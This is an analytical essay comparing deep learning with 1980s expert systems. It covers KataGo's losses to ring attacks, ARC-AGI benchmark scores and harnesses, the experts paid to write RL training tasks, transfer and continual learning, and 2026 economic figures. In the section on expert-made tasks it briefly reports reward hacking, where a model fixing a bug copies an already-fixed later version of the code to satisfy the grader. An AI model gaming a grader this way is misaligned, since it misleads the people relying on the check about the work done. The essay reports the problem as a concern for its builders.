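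In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs to KataGo: extra training on positions with rings, repeated training against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points in a single layer. Newly trained attackers beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the ring. The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, but it does not refute Russell, since transformers also have a fixed number of layers.

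KataGo examines many possible continuations before each move, but it still lost because its search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Its weights also stay fixed during play, so it can lose to a ring repeatedly, whereas a person who lost that way once would watch for it in the next game.

### Tasks designed to be new

In 2019 Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which every task was meant to be unfamiliar. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation,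 which Chollet co-founded.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task, or makes a rule depend on context. These tasks take people about five minutes each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved about half the tasks in the first version but 3 per cent of those in the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5 per cent as little more than noise.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a move from static to interactive reasoning. The designers used one check for novelty that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions joined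 together. They also deliberately made the private games, which provide the official scores, unlike the 25 public ones.

The score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 1, where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more.

| Date | System | Version | Score |
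|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | 1 | About 20% |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of o3 | 1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | 1 | 53.0% |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | 2 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 2 | 24% |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 84.6% |
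| March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 3 | 99.9% |

The competitions limited entrants' computing power, so their results are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. The common claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

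### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticised the benchmark's official harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only brief notes, and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

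The Provider Adapter harness uses these two features. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that the Standard harness is useful for comparing all companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

It is reasonable to count that memory as part of the system. The expert system R1 could not have configured a computer if its working memory had been wiped after every cycle, but nobody would have concluded that its rules were missing. A transformer likewise depends on its intermediate steps for any computation that needs more sequential operations than it has layers.

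A harness can also contain solutions. Before the benchmark's release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Its human designers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. By contrast, the adapter only manages the model's context, according to ARC Prize.

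TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. It also warns that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two figures come from different harnesses. Both points are correct, but the headline goes too far. With similar memory features, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent, even on the easier public games. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra in about two months. Memory accounts for much of the gap between Astra's scores in the two harnesses, but not for most of its improvement over Sol.

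Running in the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need far more exploration than people, an expectation that proved wrong within six months. However, if the $18,817 for the best run covered the 55 semi-private games, each game cost about $340, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

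A more serious problem is that the comparison counts only actions within the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for earlier experience, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practiced on similar games during training, and neither harness measures it. The evidence also came from only one company. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's competing Fable 5 had no published result at the time.

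### Why the scores rose

A model may solve a new task because it has a general procedure, because its training covered very similar tasks, or because it searches or adapts during the test. These explanations have different implications for whether deep learning is narrow, and the history of ARC contains evidence for all three.

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples, so the range of tasks it could solve depended on which operations its designer had included. The best entries in 2024 used test-time training, which trains a network further on each task's examples before it answers. Reasoning models search by writing out possible rules and checking them. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without such methods still did badly on version 1 in March 2026, even though their training data had grown enormously since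 2019. Evidently, storing more knowledge was not enough by itself to solve these tasks.

The same paper suggests that training data probably came to cover versions 1 and 2 later. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few new puzzles will differ much from those in the training data. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC files use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC data. This does not show how much that data helped, since knowing the colour code is not enough to solve a puzzle.

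*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, gives another reason for doubt. People and AI systems find different tasks hard, and the survey infers from this that systems that fail on tasks people find easy rely on surface features. The difference does suggest that AI systems use different methods from people, but those methods need not be superficial. Nanda and colleagues' network used trigonometry to add numbers, which few people would do, and its method worked for every pair.

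Astra played more as if it were using a general procedure. Its notes described the games in a compact notation that it invented as it played. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added the rules of combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

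This is close to what Darwiche meant by a model-based approach. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic models of the world. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that outsiders know little about how the system works. The written models do not support his 2018 claim that networks have no general way to extrapolate, unless the ability comes from a component that is not a network.

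The three explanations can all be true. Practice on thousands of varied games could teach a network a general method for investigating games, which it then applies by testing ideas during play. Testing the network on problems further from its training data would show how general the method is. If performance falls steeply when the games are not grid-based, or when nobody has fixed a goal, coverage explained much of the success. ARC Prize says that all its games have predictable mechanics and fixed goals, and that it does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence.

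Chollet was an early reviewer of that assessment, which calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization". *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, had been more sceptical in April 2026. It grants that reasoning models have some ability to handle new problems but argues that they can automate a domain only if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". That contrast seems too strong. Feigenbaum built DENDRAL because chemists reason well about molecules only when they know a great deal about them. Still, people solve the ARC games without special preparation, and they may need far less earlier practice than the models do.

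### How earlier predictions have fared

In his 2017 post on the Keras blog, Chollet predicted that a deep learning model would not learn to write software from a product manager's description, even if trained on millions of descriptions and the matching code. He extended the claim to anything that requires reasoning or long-term planning.

Coding agents, which write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes, have refuted this. *ARC-AGI-3* itself attributes the success of Claude Code and Codex to improved reasoning and predicts that agents will transform software engineering. Chollet's original prediction may still hold for the narrow set-up he described, because these agents do not map a description to a codebase in a single step and their training includes far more than pairs of descriptions and code. But his broader claim about reasoning and planning was not limited to that set-up.

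AI agents helped translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The project is impressive, but it doesn't test the prediction, because it began from existing code, which specifies what a program should do much more precisely than a product manager would. Astra's tools for the maze game are much smaller, but they go beyond Chollet's challenge in one respect, because Astra had no description and had to discover the requirements by playing.

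*Deep Learning with Python* makes a later version of the claim, that deep-learning models cannot on their own adapt to substantially new situations by writing new programs at the time of use. Astra's programs appear to contradict this. Chollet could answer that a model with long chains of thought and a code interpreter is more than a deep-learning model on its own. The evidence better supports his view that larger models and more data would not be enough. Language models that answer without reasoning steps remained weak on ARC-AGI-1, and the large gains came with a change of method.

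In interviews conducted in 2019 and early 2020, 25 researchers, in fields from machine learning to philosophy, disagreed widely and named 40 limitations of deep learning. One was an insufficient ability to build and parse sentences according to grammatical rules, which is now a poor description of language models. Others concerned abstraction, planning, and learning by intervening in the world. ARC-AGI-3 requires a little of all three, in a world much simpler than the real one. The KataGo attacks show that another worry, failure outside the training data, was justified for at least one system that was superhuman at its task.

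One of the more optimistic interviewees expected incremental steps, such as training networks on public code from the website GitHub, to lead all the way to superintelligence. Training on code did turn out to be important, but incremental progress has not yet led to superintelligence. Pessimists expected deep learning to need new algorithmic ideas. Chains of thought and training on checkable answers could count as such ideas or as ordinary improvements, so both groups can claim some support from what followed.

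### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem should be a good test of novelty, because no training text contains its solution, but a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which was useful but not new mathematics.

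Other results have passed independent checks. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind reported on FunSearch, in which a language model proposes short programs, a computer scores them, and the model builds on the best ones. One task was to find a large set of points in eight dimensions, with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three points in a line. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer can verify the set by checking 130,816 pairs. The result is certainly correct and new, but it depended heavily on search, since the computer discarded vast numbers of useless programs.

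In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified it. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He also noted that mathematicians had earlier proved similar results by similar methods, and that people had to reconstruct what Erdős meant to ask. The proof is new, but it may not be far from the models' training data.

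OpenAI is the only source for some of its larger claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. A high score is evidence of great mathematical skill, but such a benchmark contains only problems whose answers somebody already knows. The company also states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network of points and links has a collection of closed loops that uses every link exactly twice, provided that no single link holds two parts of the network together. Mathematicians have tried to prove it since the 1970s, so if specialists outside OpenAI confirmed a proof, it would be much stronger evidence of an ability to handle new problems than a benchmark score.

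## Which faults of expert systems have returned in deep learning?

Brittleness, the fault behind KataGo's losses, was one of the reasons companies gave up on expert systems. Senator also lists a lack of common sense, an inability to learn, difficulty with incomplete or uncertain information, and the expense of building and maintaining the systems. He adds that many systems did only a small part of a professional's job, so they had little effect on productivity.

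Deep learning has mostly overcome expert systems' lack of common sense. MYCIN's treatment for cholera ignored the risk that the patient would die before it worked. Medical writing often warns that cholera kills by dehydration, and a language model learns this from the text without anyone having to decide that it matters. Incomplete information is also less of an obstacle, because a network produces an output for any input. But this means that a language model can write a fluent answer about a subject its training data didn't cover, whereas a rule-based program does nothing when none of its rules match.

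Mistakes have also become harder to fix. Senator points out that text from the internet may be inaccurate and people can hardly examine what a network has stored in its weights. Engineers could trace R1's mistakes to particular rules, but a language model's mistake seldom comes from a single weight that they could correct, and further training that fixes one answer can change others.

### Experts are back at work

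Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It removed the need to interview experts and write rules, since people had already put a great deal of their knowledge into books and web pages. But AI companies now pay experts for problems and tests to use in later training.

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people who build or buy these materials. An environment is a setting where a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction together with a grader, which scores the model's attempt. In one example, the environment is a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for financial firms. The model has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader checks the figures.

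The model attempts each task many times, and reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that scored well. If every attempt gets the same score, no strategy stands out to be strengthened, so a task has to be difficult but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. A batch of 64 attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of including a success if the success rate is 2 per cent, but about a 6 per cent chance if the rate is 0.1 per cent.

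A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of Slack, an office messaging program, at around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, and ignoring the cost of the environments, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. By comparison, the expert system R1 had 480 rules about configuration in 1980. Still, computing costs far more than experts do. OpenAI's computing for research and development was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

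Mercor, a large supplier of experts, began as a recruitment company. By February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, and paid them a total of over $1.5 million a day (Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing Business Insider). Investors valued the company at $20 billion that November, about twice its value a year earlier (CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026)). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. His claim is weak evidence because he sells that knowledge, but his customers' spending also supports it.

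These experts have an easier job than the engineers who taught McDermott, because they supply a problem and a way to check the answer but don't have to explain how they would solve it. This avoids the difficulty the Dreyfus brothers described, that experts who are asked for their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners.

The difficulty returns when no simple check exists. To grade a legal memo, an expert may write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model applies to the answer. The memo might lose two points, for example, if it overlooks the deadline for bringing a claim. This is an if-then rule from a human expert, although it judges answers instead of producing them. Experts may find it as hard to state what makes an answer good as to state how they reached it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same tests, but some are better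 designed in ways the tests don't measure.

A grader can also reward the wrong thing. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and copy it. Interviewees repeatedly named this problem, known as reward hacking, as a top concern, and one founder said that preventing it takes many rounds of checking the grader. Another said that finding experts is not very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck has therefore returned in a milder form. The difficulty now is getting a large supply of reliable tests, rather than a statement of the expert's rules.

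### Does training on one skill help with others?

Laboratories pay to teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this as a sign that the models lack generality, since people don't rehearse every program they might need before starting a job. He argues that if models will soon learn such skills at work, the special training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

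Patel illustrates the point with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that this was a textbook deep learning problem and would be easy to train for. Patel agrees, but he thinks the researcher overlooked what makes a human worker valuable. Other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and the biologist's other tasks change from day to day. Building a dataset and training a model for each of them would be impractical.

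One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. A second reply is that labs only need to train an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve this. He adds that a lab with this plan would have no reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

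A company might buy such training even if it expected a better learner in three years, because customers pay for slides and that income pays for research. The spending is therefore good evidence about what models lack now and weaker evidence about how long they will lack it.

A more direct reply is that the training transfers to new tasks. If practice on thousands of varied tasks teaches a model how to approach tasks in general, the experts don't have to supply each skill separately. Experiments with smaller, openly available models partly support this view.

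Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. They then trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts also improved in other domains, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general ability. Imitation also changed the model's internal activations and choice of words much more than reinforcement did. These larger changes plausibly explain the loss, because reinforcement works with answers that the model was already inclined to give.

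But for the same reason, reinforcement learning may add little that is new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. Suppose a model solves every problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, and after training it always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, its score rises from 10 to 60 per cent. But with 100 attempts, the original model would solve nearly every problem, while the trained one would still solve only 60 per cent.

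The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison, each model had 1,024 attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The original model solved every problem that the trained one did, plus four more.

The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for most of those problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the whole result.

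Longer and more varied training can extend the range of problems a model solves. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Its score on the logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, including a type of puzzle that was not in its training data.

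How far a skill transfers also depends on the domain. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other domains, but to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables, they needed training in the domain itself. The researchers attribute this to pretraining text, which contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science but little of the other three.

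These studies are consistent if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and, with enough varied practice, sometimes combines them into new ones. Then a language model's breadth comes largely from pretraining, which had no equivalent in R1. But the evidence also partly supports Patel, since transfer was weakest where the model had the least prior exposure, and a company's private procedures don't appear in pretraining text. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers publish few experiments of this kind. People who buy training tasks have noticed similar differences, and a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

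### Learning after deployment

R1 needed constant maintenance because Digital kept changing its products. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that R1 had grown to about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed every year, and that the system was becoming harder to change.

Language models have a related problem. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so using the model does not change them. If a clerk corrects a model that has put the wrong tax code on an invoice, the model can apply the correction for the rest of the conversation, but it will make the same mistake in a new one. A human assistant would remember the correction, and would also become faster and develop a sense of which invoices look wrong. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that large companies were not using language models to transform their work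 because the models could not learn in this way. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast.

The simplest way developers make up for fixed weights is a long context window, which lets a model read manuals, past correspondence and its own earlier work before it answers. Some models accept about a million tokens, which would hold 50 working days of an employee's reading and writing if that came to 20,000 tokens a day. The model has to process this material again in each new conversation, unless the software stores the intermediate results. It may also overlook a detail in the middle of the material.

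Another way is to give the model a memory outside its weights. The model writes notes, and the software retrieves the relevant ones later. This works well for facts, such as the right tax code, but less well for skills. Patel compares teaching a model skills this way to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next one. No student gets to practise, so the instructions have to contain everything. The knowledge engineers of the 1980s faced the same difficulty when they tried to put an expert's skill into words.

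A developer can also continue training the weights, but new training can damage what the network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose Digital had introduced a master tape drive that could control fifteen slaves, and somebody trained the single-unit network only on orders for the new drive. The ratio of its weights would drift from 1 to −7 towards 1 to −15, and the unit would begin to pass faulty orders for the old drive. A larger network could learn both limits, but its training would have to include old orders too, because the gradient depends only on the examples used in training. The 14-billion-parameter model that lost general ability while imitating mathematical solutions is probably an example of catastrophic forgetting.

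Companies therefore retrain on a mixture of old and new data and release a new version. This keeps a model's general knowledge reasonably current, but it doesn't teach the model an individual customer's habits. A separate version for each customer could learn them, and Foody expects many companies to train their own versions from open models. Each version then needs its own data, tests and maintenance, as each expert system did.

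Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching human learning might take another five to ten years. The inability to learn has therefore only partly gone away. Unlike R1, a language model learns within a conversation, but it loses what it learned unless somebody stores it in another form.

### Could anyone have written the rules?

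If experts could write down everything they know, notes would be enough. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that this is impossible in principle. His conclusion would make the difference between the two technologies absolute, because the abilities that make language models valuable would be exactly the ones no expert system could have. He argues by contradiction:

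1. Suppose that a language model can be fully explained, so that some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

The expert systems people have built were weaker, but Cheng's argument reaches a contradiction only if every possible expert system is weaker, including those nobody has written. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using instructions that people had largely written by hand, though before its victory someone could have argued that no set of instructions ever would.

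A set of rules that matches a language model also already exists, because the model runs on an ordinary computer, which multiplies and adds numbers according to a program. An engineer could turn each operation into a rule such as "multiply this number by 0.37 and add the result to that one". The resulting system would give the same answers as the model, but much more slowly.

Cheng could object that nobody could read such a set of rules, but that depends on what "human-readable" means. Anyone can read a single rule, though nobody could take in all of them, since reading the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at one per second would take about 250 years. If the whole set has to be short enough to understand, the argument concerns only short sets of rules. There may well be no short set that describes everything a language model does, and Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation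 much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. But the failure of expert systems doesn't prove that no such set exists, and he acknowledges that the theorem supports only a trade-off between simplicity and completeness.

His other argument is about the kind of knowledge experts have. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and each of these affects the others. Cheng first grants that a thick enough manual could describe the skill in theory, though not in practice. Later he says no manual could do so even in theory, because separate rules cannot capture variables that continuously affect one another.

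Many scientific rules do this. Newton's laws describe planets whose positions continuously affect one another, and a computer can apply them in small steps to predict the motion as accurately as anyone needs. Engineers have written control programs that keep a bicycle upright, although Cheng disputes Harry Collins's claim that the physics of riding one is explicable in principle. Cheng's argument fits language models even less well than carving. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so a model that uses such numbers is discrete, however smooth its behaviour appears.

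Continuous parameters don't prevent a readable explanation. Gradient descent adjusted all the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network together, but the researchers could describe in three steps how it adds numbers. Before they did, the network would have seemed to contain knowledge that nobody could write down.

Cheng also considers whether a model could explain itself, and uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that it couldn't. By that theorem, no consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, can prove every true statement of arithmetic. A program can still print a complete copy of its own code, and programmers write such programs as an exercise. Whether people could understand a model's account of itself is a separate question.

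Models can be valuable even for tasks that people know how to explain. Companies pay for models that convert files between formats or apply a published tax rule, and programmers could write instructions for either task. Conversely, some of what nobody can explain in a model is worthless, such as the gaps in Llama 3's arithmetic.

There is much better support for the weaker conclusion that the practical difference between the two technologies is how they acquire knowledge. Decades of work on expert systems failed to produce rules for many things that people do easily, while gradient descent found weights for some of them within weeks. This difference is weak evidence about generality, because a network that only recognises faces also contains knowledge that people cannot state.

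### Large pipes and small pipes

Even when expert systems worked, they often changed little. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is a small part of a doctor's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's time, a program that does all of it instantly lets her see at most 11 per cent more patients. In large companies, many people may handle parts of a single transaction, so the database they share matters more than any reasoning program.

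The economist Robin Hanson expected deep learning to disappoint for a related reason. *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, his 2016 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares two innovations in plumbing. One makes pipes of every size cheaper, and the other helps only with the largest. Large pipes make impressive demonstrations, but most of the value is in small ones, so the second innovation has a limited effect on the economy.

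Hanson thought deep learning was like the second innovation. It needed plenty of data and skilled staff, so it suited large prediction problems. Most firms had small ones, and an expert he cited thought they would do better to clean up their data and use linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to past cases. Many were trying the fashionable method on problems it didn't suit. If deep learning were about to replace half of all jobs, as a well-known forecast had suggested, Hanson would have expected it to succeed astonishingly often in many kinds of application. Instead, he heard that most attempts produced less value than older methods.

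This was a reasonable description of deep learning in 2016, when each application needed its own dataset and trained network. Pretraining lowered the cost of each new application. If a custom system costs $200,000 to build, a firm will build one only for a problem worth more than that. If a general model can do the job after someone writes a page of instructions, problems worth a few hundred dollars become worth attempting. Hanson's remark about linear regression may still hold for predictions from small tables of numbers, but people have found small uses for language models elsewhere, such as drafting letters and writing short programs.

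Three years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson extended the argument to intelligence. He argued that in industry, education and biology, most value comes from many specific tools and little from the most general ones. He expected intelligence to be similar, and thought human minds are clever mainly because they contain many powerful tools that are not fully general. Progress would then consist of many small improvements, and he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

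On this view, training a model skill by skill is the normal way to build a broad intelligence, and Patel would be wrong to see the work of Mercor's contractors as a sign of failure. The view also weakens the comparison with expert systems, since a person would be a collection of special tools too. But Hanson said a large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. Pretraining looks like such an innovation, because a single method brought translation, programming and conversation at about the same time. He could answer that pretraining needed decades of small advances in chips, data and software.

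Senator compares the expert systems boom of the 1980s with today's AI boom. Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985, or roughly $3 billion in 2024 prices. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, though this covers every kind of AI. The 1980s boom also depended on special computers built in small numbers to run Lisp, then the language of most AI research. Cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Today's special chips come from some of the richest companies and work alongside ordinary computing equipment.

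Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and loses funding, as happened with expert systems. In realism, people learn what it can do and use it as one component among others. In explosion, it meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He considers realism the most likely outcome and hopes for it. Expert systems partly reached realism after their collapse, when databases and other ordinary software absorbed their rules.

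### Money, customers and output per hour

So far, figures from 2026 do not fit well with disillusionment, but their sources have different interests. Anthropic published its accounts in October because it planned to sell shares to the public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures productivity, has no such financial interest.

| Figure | Who supplied it | Value |
|---|---|---|
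| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | Anthropic | $4.59 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | Anthropic | $33.24 billion |
| Customers that brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months | Anthropic | More than 11,900 |
| Organisations that use AI for at least one function | The organisations, in a survey | 78% |
| US output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Up 2.1% on a year earlier |
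| Average yearly growth in US output per hour since late 2019 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.2%, against 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 |

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) provides the revenue figures. They are Anthropic's own, but false figures in a share prospectus carry legal penalties, and the money came from customers. The article also reports a net loss of $104 billion over the same period, much of it from changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, not from the cost of running the business.

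More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) adds that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies don't usually increase their spending that much on a product that fails its trials. Senator cites a 2025 finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, but it predates most of this growth.

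The survey figure of 78 per cent, also from Senator, is less informative, because an organisation counts as a user if one department has a chatbot. None of these numbers measures how much more work the customers get done.

Output per hour is closer to what Hanson and Senator had in mind. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth than in the previous business cycle, but the comparison starts in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the agency doesn't attribute the change to AI. AI's effect could easily be too small to detect. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, would be only about 0.2% of the US economy even if every customer were American.

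Patel thinks AI companies earn so little compared with the workers they might replace because their models lack ability, not because firms are slow to adopt them. He argues that firms hire skilled immigrants and put them to work quickly, so they would do the same with equally capable models. In December 2025 he put the revenue of AI laboratories about four orders of magnitude below what such models would earn. In its filing, Anthropic estimates the economic value of the world's knowledge workers at over $40 trillion in 2025, about 600 times the company's annual rate of revenue. The gap is still enormous, but within a year of Patel's estimate it was below three orders of magnitude for one company alone.

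A direct test supports him on ability. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two highest on its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a single small research organisation, but no laboratory chose the tasks to show off its model.

Some investors also have doubts, and before Anthropic's sale of shares they lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Hanson's prediction that the boom would "soon bust" has nevertheless failed, because the boom has lasted ten years. His broader claim, that the technology would not remake the world economy within two decades, cannot be confirmed until 2036.

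Sales across many industries do show a technical difference between expert systems and deep learning. Buyers of an empty expert-system shell had to fill it with knowledge of their own field, whereas thousands of companies can now start with the same model weights, rather than separate programs, and add only instructions and documents.

But customers in many industries may be buying the same few skills. Anthropic credits much of its growth to products such as Claude Code, which writes software, and every large company needs software. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025. Selling to every industry doesn't show that a product can learn unfamiliar tasks, since spreadsheet programs do so too. Narrow systems can also be profitable, as R1 was for Digital.

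A better commercial measure of generality would be how much expert-made training a model needs before it becomes useful in a new field. If each field needs as many tasks and rubrics as the one before, companies are building expert systems by a more efficient method, but if the number falls from field to field, the training is transferring. Mercor's growth doesn't show which is happening, because its customers are both adding new fields and demanding higher standards in old ones. No laboratory has published the cost per field.
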